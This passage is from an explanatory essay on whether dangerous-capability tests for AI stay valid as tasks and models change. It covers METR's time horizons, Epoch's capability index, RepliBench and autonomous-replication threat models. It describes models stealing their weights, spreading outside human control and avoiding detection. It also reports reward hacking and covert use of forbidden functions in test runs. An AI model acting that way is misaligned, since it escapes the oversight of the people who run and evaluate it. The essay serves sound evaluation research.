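# Do dangerous-capability tests for AI measure the same thing as tasks and models change?

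## What dangerous-capability tests are and what it means for one to be valid

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a pathogen. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run their own. The results influence whether a developer releases the model and how strong its safeguards are.

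Tests with the same label can measure very different things. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank, cites two studies of whether models help people with dangerous biology. In one, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 people worked in a laboratory, and access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-stage procedure. Both studies test "uplift", the gain in human performance from access to a model. The results are compatible because writing a protocol and carrying one out are different tasks, but someone who read only one of the studies would be badly misled about biological uplift.

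The same problem arises over time, because testers replace tasks that models get too good at, and each new generation of models behaves differently when tested. If "cyber capability" scores rise from one year to the next, the models could be more capable, or the tests could now be measuring something different.

### How a score is made

A test score depends on a series of choices, and an early pilot study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), shows most of them. The researchers worked at ARC Evals, a testing group that later became METR. They were concerned about a model that could spread copies of itself outside human control, after which nobody could easily limit what it might do.

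They derived a construct from the threat. A construct is the capability that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly. Theirs was "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning a model's ability to make money, use it to get computing power, install itself on new machines, and notice when a strategy has failed and try another. They then used twelve tasks to represent the construct, ranging from finding a password in a file system to phishing a real, consenting student for university login details. Each task had four sets of instructions: one for the model, one for the person who prepared the computer environment, one for an overseer who simulated the risky parts, and one for whoever judged the outcome.

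A language model only produces text, so the team wrapped it in a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and take many steps. The scaffold shows the model its goal, runs whatever command the model writes, adds the result to the prompt and asks for the next action. The score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a hacking benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of software flaw. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

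Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, also affects the result. The pilot's overseers wanted to measure the agents' ability rather than their willingness, so when a model refused, they replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue. They did this ten times in the phishing run, which was about 6% of the agent's actions.

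The next part of a test is its scoring rule. A human judge marked each run complete, partially complete or not complete, and the criteria could be generous. On a task that called for the ten most-read BBC articles, any correct title from the BBC News homepage earned partial credit. Kinniment and colleagues reported the results task by task. Later suites tend to combine results into an aggregate, such as the percentage of tasks solved or a time horizon (the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate). An aggregate weights its components, perhaps in a way nobody chose. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam for models, has 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. A plain average therefore counts law almost six times as heavily as chemistry, although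 there is no reason to think law is a better sign of general intelligence.

The chain ends at a capability threshold, the level at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three common ways for developers to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. They can simulate a large part of the threat, as the laboratory trial did. They can test for a single skill that experts consider a bottleneck. Or they can check that the new model scores below an older one that they already consider safe, which takes the fewest resources. This last method works only if a given score indicates the same level of capability in both models.

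### Where the tests came from

The programme dates from May 2023, when Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, persuasion and manipulation, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation. They wanted developers to test for these before and during training and again before release, and to delay or pause training if the results were bad enough. They also warned that if evaluation questions leaked into training data, a good result would no longer indicate low risk.

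ARC Evals tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release. In the published pilot, the agents completed only the easiest tasks. The team had chosen tasks easier than real replication so that failing them would be evidence of safety, but it warned that the result gave no good assurance about the next generation of models.

Other developers quickly took up the approach. Google's *Gemini* (2023) report covered offensive cybersecurity, persuasion and deception, self-proliferation, and situational awareness, and drew on the ARC Evals work for its self-proliferation tests. The suite that Google DeepMind published in 2024 used nearly the same headings, with self-reasoning in place of situational awareness. Developers also began to write safety frameworks that tied such tests to decisions, and by April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum listed frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft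 and OpenAI. Barnett and Thiergart note that the early frameworks relied on a "safety buffer", the hope that weaker precursor skills would show up in tests well before the dangerous ones did. Such a buffer depends on comparing results across successive models.

The category names used in dangerous-capability tests have lasted, but the tasks grouped under them have varied. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) still includes cyber offence, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception and self-replication. "Autonomy", for example, has meant copying oneself in one test suite and finishing long software jobs in another.

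### Construct validity and its relatives

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI developers did, because anxiety and intelligence can't be observed directly either. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out what it takes to justify the claim that a test measures such a thing. Some tests don't need this justification. An employer who gives applicants a block-stacking test only cares whether the score predicts good work, and can check that directly. A tester can also sometimes define the full set of relevant items and sample from it. Construct validity becomes the issue when no outcome or set of items is fully adequate to define what is being tested. This is the case for dangerous capabilities, because the decisive outcome would be a catastrophe and nobody can list all the ways to cause one.

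To check what a test measures, researchers can state a theory of what it measures and see whether the scores behave as the theory predicts. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition. Ambition looks unlikely once the scores are also found to correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to observations a nomological network, and they hold that a construct without one is not scientific.

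They note that physicists treat the temperature of the sun and of a gas in the laboratory as one quantity, although they measure the two by entirely different methods, because theory connects them. So replacing every task in a suite need not change what it measures, provided that something comparable to thermodynamics links the old tasks to the new. They also note that if one psychologist takes "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not.

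AI benchmarks often fall short of this standard. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. They found recurring faults in the choice of phenomenon, tasks and scoring that undermine the claims made for the benchmarks. Psychology has also fallen short. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers ever followed the 1955 advice.

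Content validity, one of several narrower kinds of evidence for construct validity, is the degree to which the tasks cover the whole construct and nothing else. Shevlane and colleagues define persuasion broadly, as shaping people's beliefs and getting them to do things they otherwise would not, but the one manipulation test they describe is a game in which the model must get an unwitting partner to say a chosen word. The game covers only a small part of persuasion and also tests a fair amount of wordplay. The ARC Evals pilot has a gap in coverage too. Its agents often failed to open accounts with web services, which would be a real obstacle for a model outside human control, but the testers supplied the accounts for most tasks.

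External validity is the degree to which results hold outside the test, in real work or real misuse. The protocol-writing study provides little evidence about this because it ends before any lab work. In the phishing task, the overseer decided how the victim would respond, following the task's rules, so a success would partly reflect the testers' ideas about victims.

Convergent evidence is agreement among tests that share a label, and discriminant evidence is a weaker relation between tests with different labels. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for both in the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, did badly because model rankings on BBQ accuracy followed rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than rankings on other bias benchmarks. One BBQ item describes Maria and John often going to the gym together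 and asks who is strong; the right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might pick John, but so might one that just reasons poorly. When formats were sorted into three types, a shared scoring format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). The study used only single-turn questions, so it gives reason to check agent-based hacking or autonomy suites for similar problems but doesn't show that they have them.

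### Measurement invariance

Comparing generations of models requires one more property. Measurement invariance holds when two models of equal ability have the same chance on each task, whatever generation they belong to:

P(success on task *i* | ability, generation) = P(success on task *i* | ability)

The vertical bar means "given". Once we know a model's ability, knowing its generation should not help us predict its score. A newer generation may well score higher because it is more able, but it must not score higher for any other reason. *Comparing Frequentist and Bayesian Methods for Factorial Invariance with Latent Distribution Heterogeneity* gives a human example, a verbal analogy question that mentions the American football player Joe Montana. More women than men may get it wrong because they haven't heard of him, which has nothing to do with verbal ability.

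A failure of validity can raise a score without any change in ability. Suppose two hypothetical models, Old and New, take a test of ten equally hard hacking tasks. A standard formula for test-taking gives the chance of success on a task as 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is ability and b is the task's difficulty. If θ = 0 for both models and b = 0 for every task, each model has a 50% chance on each task, and Old's expected score is 50%. Now suppose New's training data included solutions to four of the tasks, which raise its chance on those four to 95% and help with nothing else. New's expected score is then (4 × 0.95 + 6 × 0.50)/10, or 68%. That is 18 points higher than Old's, although the two models have equal ability and would have the same expected score on ten unseen tasks.

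A model with greater underlying ability, with θ = 0.75, would also be expected to score 68%, so the total score can't distinguish it from New. With enough runs, the results on individual tasks can, because the more capable model would succeed about 68% of the time on every task, while New would succeed 95% of the time on four tasks and 50% on the other six. Cronbach and Meehl made the same distinction for schoolchildren. Coaching counts against a test's validity if it improves only test-taking, but not if it improves the pupil's schoolwork too.

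A test task that seems new may resemble material a model has already seen. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a music-harmony task on which a hidden test checked four vocal ranges that the instructions never mentioned. When researchers wrote the start of Kimi-K3.1-Pro's reasoning and had it list its instructions, the model produced all four ranges. One proposed remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test, so that prior exposure matters less. But *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) explains that, on reasoning tasks, the outcome of supervised practice depends heavily on which training set the testers pick.

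Invariance can also fail without any leak. One task in the 2023 pilot was to count the dogs in an image, and the team expected an agent to succeed by finding image-recognition software or delegating the job to a human. A later model that accepts images can count the dogs directly, so the same task no longer tests resourcefulness. Sühr and colleagues conclude more generally that invariance between different language models "cannot be taken for granted".

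The evidence therefore has to separate two kinds of change. The tasks may change, as when testers write harder ones, alter the scoring or build a better scaffold. Studying this requires running the same models on both versions. The models may also change in what they have already seen, what methods they can use, or whether they recognise that they are being tested. Studying this requires fixed tasks and a close look at how each generation of models passes or fails them. In practice the two kinds of change tend to occur together, because testers replace a suite largely in response to new models' high scores.

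People who work with these tests hold roughly three views of what the scores mean. The first is that scores track a single underlying ability, which any reasonable choice of tasks would reveal. The second is that a score describes performance on a particular set of tasks, and inferring an underlying capability from it goes beyond the evidence. The third is that a test is valid or invalid only for a stated decision, such as whether to release a given model with given safeguards.

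## The view that test scores track one underlying ability

If test scores track one underlying ability, testers can replace one task suite with another and still measure the same thing, much as a laboratory can change thermometers. METR and Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, have done the most to build a common scale for this ability. METR rates a model by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete, and Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one index.

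Both groups wanted a way around saturation, which occurs when the best models score so high on a test that it no longer separates them. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch's index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is far more capable. Two recent models, meanwhile, would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They tied it to danger because a capable enough model could carry out long projects such as developing weapons.

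### How METR computes a time horizon

The original suite had 170 tasks. The 66 shortest take people between one and 30 seconds; one is to identify which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours and cover software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. A typical one is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, which takes 56 minutes. The remaining seven are research-engineering problems, which METR rates at eight hours each.

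For most of the longer tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience, put them in the same computer environment as the models, and paid bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. METR leaves out failed attempts because people often gave up for reasons that wouldn't apply to a model, such as boredom or a pay scheme that rewarded moving on to the next task. Kwa and colleagues concede that this probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, since people often failed those more than half the time. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length themselves.

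Each model then attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study and six now. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human level. Reviewers also look for runs that earned a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the intended task, known as reward hacking, and rescore them.

METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

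p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t. This is the test-taking formula from the discussion of invariance, with log t as the task's difficulty and log h as the model's ability. The added slope, β, determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. Fitting finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

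Take a hypothetical model with h = 720 minutes, or 12 hours, and β = 0.6. For a one-hour task, the natural logarithm of 720/60 is 2.485. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.491, and σ(1.491) is about 0.82, so the model should succeed about 82% of the time. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p = 0.8. That requires β(log h − log t) = log 4, and solving for t gives:

t = h × (1/4)^(1/β) = 720 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) ≈ 71 minutes

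A model with a 12-hour horizon would therefore succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person a little over an hour, and about 40% of the time on tasks that take 24 hours. These figures depend heavily on the slope. With β = 1.2 and the same 12-hour horizon, the 80% horizon would be about 3 hours 47 minutes.

METR's task suite contains families of similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others. METR therefore gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. Sixteen crossword tasks would count for 0.25 each, or four in total, a compromise between counting the family as sixteen tasks and counting it as one.

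The error bars come from a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. A computer draws a new task suite at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, sampling first families, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks. It then refits the curve. The original study repeated this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks METR wrote, but not for the kinds of task it left out.

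In ordinary test theory, analysts estimate a question's difficulty from the scores of the people who take the test. METR instead uses how long a task takes humans, so testing a new model doesn't change any older model's horizon, and a new task can join the scale once it has a human time. Cronbach and Meehl used the temperature of the sun to illustrate that measurements with little else in common need something to connect them, and METR uses human time for this purpose.

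On average, the time a task takes humans predicts models' success fairly well. When Kwa and colleagues regressed models' success rates on the logarithm of human time, they got an R² of about 0.8, meaning that task length accounted for about 80% of the variation. Models also tended to succeed on the same tasks as one another, with an average correlation of about 0.73, as one would expect if they differed mainly in how high they could reach on a single scale of difficulty. Length predicts success on individual tasks less well. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than length must also affect whether it succeeds.

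### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

When METR first published the method in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Less than a year later, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. METR had enlarged the suite in between. On 3 March 2026 it also corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which it reported had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models' horizons less.

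| Model | 50% time horizon | Before or after the March 2026 correction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 minutes | Before | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | Before | Kwa and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 29 minutes | Before | Kwa and colleagues |
| o1 | 39 minutes | Before | Kwa and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes | Before | Kwa and colleagues |
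| o3 | About 110 minutes | Before | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes | Before | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 4 hours 49 minutes | Before | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | After | METR |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | After | METR |

The last entry, for Claude Mythos Preview, is barely a measurement. When METR added this entry on 8 May 2026, it also posted a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it gives little evidence of where such a strong model's success rate would fall as tasks get longer.

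Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. For models from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon, though four to six times shorter, doubled every 204 days. When they left out the 66 very short tasks and all models from before 2023, the doubling time was 172 days, within the margin of error.

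### Epoch's common scale for models and benchmarks

Epoch's index does without human timings. Ho and colleagues assign a single difficulty to each benchmark and a single capability to each model, and relate them to the model's score like this:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

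A made-up example shows how this puts old and new models on one scale. Suppose two benchmarks, A and B, both have a slope of 1, and A's difficulty is set at 0. An old model scores 50% on A, so its capability is 0. A middle model scores 88% on A, so its capability is 2. It scores 50% on B, so B's difficulty is also 2. A new model takes only B and scores 73%, so its capability is 3. The old and new models have no test in common, but the middle model links them. The equation also predicts that the old model would score 12% on B and the new model would score 95% on A.

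A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with three or fewer scores because the method depends on overlap in the benchmarks that models took. The data determine only relative positions, so the researchers fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It now uses a Bayesian fit, which gives every model except those two an interval around its score. An index value means nothing alone, but Epoch says a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's horizon when the index launched.

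Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the index as "saturation-proof", and Ho and colleagues have some evidence that the trend doesn't depend on particular benchmarks. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, where GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. When the researchers refitted their statistical model 100 times, each time dropping a random share of the benchmarks, the median rise was 0.54 units a year and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This is the most direct support for the idea that any reasonable choice of tasks would show the same ability.

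However, the pool of benchmarks leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. Cybench was the only one devoted to hacking, and none measured persuasion. Dropping benchmarks from this pool can't show what would happen if someone added very different tasks.

Ho and colleagues also looked for evidence that developers train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. They compared nine benchmarks on which leading developers had reported scores with ten on which they had not. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first set, equal to a little over a fifth of a year's progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps about as large (the average p-value was 0.22), so the result doesn't show that developers inflated their scores, but with only 19 benchmarks it doesn't rule out a modest effect either.

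The index agrees fairly well with METR's measure, though the two define difficulty differently. Ho and colleagues predicted the logarithm of METR's horizons from their capability scores with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median R² of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Both scales also suggest that progress sped up in 2024. The yearly gain in Epoch's data roughly doubled from about April 2024, and Kwa and colleagues saw signs of faster growth from 2024.

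This agreement is less impressive than it looks because both scales rise with release date, and any two measures that rise steadily for several years will correlate. A harder test would be to use the index to predict which of two models released in the same month has the longer horizon.

Ho and colleagues don't believe that one number fully describes a model. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. The weighting is also somewhat arbitrary, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence. The fit probably also overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them yet. Testers who replace a saturated test with a much harder one will have this problem until some models start to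 pass it.

### Why errors in single values may not matter

People who defend these scales care more about the trend than about any one model's score. Kwa and colleagues measured horizons from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a 3,300-fold increase. Getting one value wrong by a factor of two hardly changes a line drawn through that range. Many of the errors are also shared across models. If METR wrote unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon would be too long, but the growth from one model to the next would stay about the same.

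In their forecasting example, if models continued the trend from o1's 39-minute horizon, they would take 4.8 years from o1's release to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours). They would reach it 0.6 years later if the true horizons were half as long as measured, and 4.8 years later if the true doubling time were twice as long as measured. A twofold error in the trend's slope therefore shifts the forecast date eight times as far as a twofold error in its level.

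The argument still works for newer models. The time horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in early 2019 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. That is about 14.4 doublings in seven years, or one every 5.8 months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were only 6 hours, the average doubling time would be 6.3 months, and if it were 24 hours, 5.5 months.

But this protection weakens over shorter periods, especially if the errors grow from one generation of models to the next. Suppose newer models were so well adapted to this kind of test that the measured horizon of Opus 4.6 was ten times too long, while those of the early models were right. The average doubling time since 2019 would then be 7.6 months instead of 5.8, which is still rapid growth. Measured from GPT-4's 8.6 minutes in November 2023, the doubling time over the 27 months to Opus 4.6 is 4.2 months, and the same correction would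 raise it to 8.8. A severe failure of measurement invariance would therefore leave the long-run trend recognisable but could eliminate the apparent acceleration since 2024.

The slope did change with the tasks when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified. Horizons doubled about every 70 days there, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the team's own suite. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon 7.8 times as long on METR's tasks as on SWE-bench, while o1's was slightly shorter on METR's tasks.

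Their explanation is that the human times were inaccurate. For SWE-bench, annotators had guessed how long each fix would take an engineer who knew the code a little. When METR had people attempt four of the fixes rated at under 15 minutes, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. If the times assigned to easy tasks are too short, weak models look weaker than they are and progress looks faster than it is. This explanation is plausible, though it rests on very few timings, and it is compatible with both suites measuring the same ability. It also means a new suite can't be relied on to give the same slope unless someone times people on it in the same way.

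### The limits Kwa set out, and what he still defends

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, wrote a note, published by METR, on how people had misread the measure. His first point was that a time horizon is the amount of human work, done one step after another, that a model can replace with a 50% success rate, not the length of time the model can work by itself. Models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve, so a model with a four-hour horizon may never work for four hours.

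A company also can't hand over every task shorter than the horizon. Kwa points out that some work is only worth automating if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR's suite can't measure reliability that high. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks in each length range, with almost no scoring errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

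Kwa also insists the individual values are imprecise. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and he says he doesn't know whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are a bit more precise, because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks, but he sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. If a safety policy set a threshold at, say, eight hours, the Opus 4.5 result would not clearly show whether the model had crossed it.

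How METR measures human task times adds more uncertainty. Top engineers would be faster than the people it hired, which would shorten every horizon. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would lengthen the task times by about 25%, and counting failed attempts would lengthen them too.

Kwa also raises several points about the tasks. METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, which could bias the selection. Developers can train models on anything a computer can grade, so a computer-graded test may well overstate what models can do on other tasks. Horizons also differ between domains by orders of magnitude. Nobody can say what a three-year horizon would mean, because nearly any three-year project would involve going back and forth with a person, and the suite contains no tasks like that.

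Kwa still stands by the core results. He thinks the method turns benchmark scores into an intuitive comparison with people, and that horizons spanning several orders of magnitude are enough to estimate the rate of progress on software and research tasks. He cared most about the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the projection that models would reach a one-month horizon around 2030. Whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds makes little difference to either number.

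He is less confident about the newest models. METR was running short of tasks longer than two hours, and his colleague Tom Cunningham had pointed out that most of the longer tasks had no human timings, only estimates. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

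## The view that scores describe a set of tasks and not a capability

Someone could accept every number in METR's series and still deny that they show how autonomous models are becoming. On this view, a score records how a model did on certain tasks under certain rules, and saying that the model has some amount of autonomy is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

The argument for this view starts with how test tasks are chosen. A pollster can generalise from a thousand voters because she picks them at random from a list of all voters. Testers of autonomy have no such list of tasks, so they write ones they can think of, pay for and grade. Bean and colleagues give an example from mathematics. The AIME, a school competition, bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. Requiring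 that a computer be able to grade every task could similarly limit what an autonomy score means.

When testers keep the label "autonomy" but change the tasks under it, results from different years look more comparable than they are. This has happened several times since 2023.

### What "autonomy" has meant since 2023

In the 2023 pilot, autonomy meant being able to survive and spread without human help. The tasks included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, placing a phone call and finding the email addresses of a company's new employees, and people graded the results. Four agents built from versions of GPT-4 and Claude each tried all twelve tasks. They succeeded in nine of the 48 runs, and all four failed the same eight tasks.

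Kinniment and colleagues varied the obstacles so that scores wouldn't all jump when a single skill improved. They also didn't require an agent to be able to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because they wanted the threshold to be useful even if someone had already leaked the weights.

In its 2024 suite, Google DeepMind called the capability "self-proliferation" and divided the tasks into milestones, so a model could show progress without finishing. Counting milestones can give a very different result from counting completed tasks, since a model that reached the second-last milestone on every task would look strong on milestones but score zero on completed tasks.

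In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tested replication again, this time in separate parts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) divides replication into two parts. The first is a model's ability to steal its weights and copy them to an outside server, which the 2023 definition left out. The second is its ability to adapt to its new environment. A model that could run a profitable business from a leaked copy of itself, but couldn't make the copy, would meet the 2023 definition but not the 2026 one.

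The institute has since reported that models' success on replication-related tasks rose from under 5% to over 60%, but cautioned that this does not show that models could replicate in real conditions. Suppose, for example, that replication takes eight steps in a row and a model has an independent 60% chance of completing each. With one try per step, it would complete all eight less than 2% of the time (0.6⁸ ≈ 0.017). With up to three tries per step, its chance at each would rise to 93.6%, and it would complete all eight about 59% of the time. A 60% score on separate tasks is compatible with either result, depending on whether a mistake in real conditions would get the model caught or locked out before it could try again.

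METR meanwhile turned to the software and research tasks behind its time horizons, all of which a computer grades. Kwa and colleagues report that none of these tasks involves interacting with another agent, few require careful use of a limited resource, very few penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it. A task like the 2023 phishing attack wouldn't fit, because it needs a victim who can become suspicious. Uuk and colleagues count this suite as evidence about "agency" and RepliBench as evidence about "autonomous replication", which they treat as separate properties.

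RE-Bench, which supplies the seven eight-hour tasks in METR's suite, covers only AI research. One task requires a model to write a faster program for a graphics chip, and another requires it to repair a language model with scrambled internal word representations. The raw score is a running time, an error rate or a win rate, depending on the task. METR's pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. They could use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark. On one task, models sometimes used forbidden functions indirectly, which the automatic scoring couldn't detect, though Kwa and colleagues say this didn't meaningfully affect their results.

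Some of the pilot's tasks resemble later ones. Models had to look up facts on Wikipedia in both the pilot and METR's later suite, and one of the pilot's hardest tasks, retraining a small language model, would fit in RE-Bench. But a model could do very well at RE-Bench without being able to open a bank account, and the 2023 definition of autonomy included making money. Anyone who treats the pilot and METR's latest horizons as one trend in "autonomy" is assuming that the same ability underlies both.

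### Two audits of the evidence

The review by Bean and colleagues shows how often benchmark developers leave this kind of assumption untested. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model cut them to 522, and the 29 experts selected 445 for full review. The experts answered 21 questions about what each paper claimed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its conclusions.

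Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their items only from data that was easy to get. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

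These judgements are imprecise. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers language-model benchmarks in general, published up to 2024, and METR does better than most of them because it times people, reports intervals and publishes a list of limitations. So the review is a good reason to doubt that a benchmark measures what its name says until someone has checked, but it doesn't show that any particular autonomy suite fails that check.

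Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies much closer to the subject. The studies covered eight properties that could contribute to humans losing control of an AI system, including agency, autonomous replication, persuasion and strategic deception. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 study-property pairs. Three authors independently rated the construct, content and external validity of each pair as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority rating stood.

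No study received a "reasonable" rating for external validity. METR's time-horizon paper received "proceed with caution" on all three counts, although one of the three raters thought its construct validity was insufficient. The final verdict on most properties, including agency and persuasion, was "weakly plausible". That verdict describes the quality and direction of the evidence and isn't an estimate of probability.

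Uuk and colleagues rated autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they found contradicted each other. One, by Pan and colleagues, reported that AI systems had replicated themselves without human help. The other, RepliBench, indicated that models fell short. Both studies had reasonable construct validity. According to Uuk and colleagues, one tested many separate tasks and the other a few integrated scenarios, and neither showed a model sustaining itself through a realistic series of obstacles, such as getting resources and avoiding detection.

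Two competently built tests of "autonomous replication" therefore produced opposite results in the same year, as the task-set view would predict. Someone who thinks both tests measure a single ability could reply that they only set different pass marks. Running the same models on both tests would help to settle this. If both ranked the models in the same order, the disagreement would be about where to set the pass mark.

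The audit has limits, which its authors discuss. It covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it misses Claude Opus 4.5 and the later models in METR's series. The authors picked studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking positive results. The ratings are also subjective. Any two raters gave the same mark about 73% of the time, but they would have agreed about 64% of the time by chance, because almost four-fifths of all marks were "proceed with caution". Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is only 0.24. The authors point out that kappa tends to be low when one category dominates, and that an alternative measure gives 0.67. Whichever measure is used, a scale on which most marks are the same can't separate good studies from mediocre ones very well.

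Poor external validity may also be unavoidable for the most dangerous capabilities, because no responsible researcher would release a model to see whether it spreads. Uuk and colleagues therefore warn against treating a lack of strong evidence for a capability as evidence that models lack it.

### The attacks on METR's graph, and the replies

METR's graph has drawn the most detailed criticism, partly because people cite it to support much broader claims about AI progress. Critics object that the original suite had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range that the best models' time horizons moved through during 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but on none of those lasting two to four. The longer group had only about six tasks, mostly hacking contests, and Anthropic may have been cautious about training the model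 to hack. Failing all of them helped pull the model's estimated time horizon below an hour.

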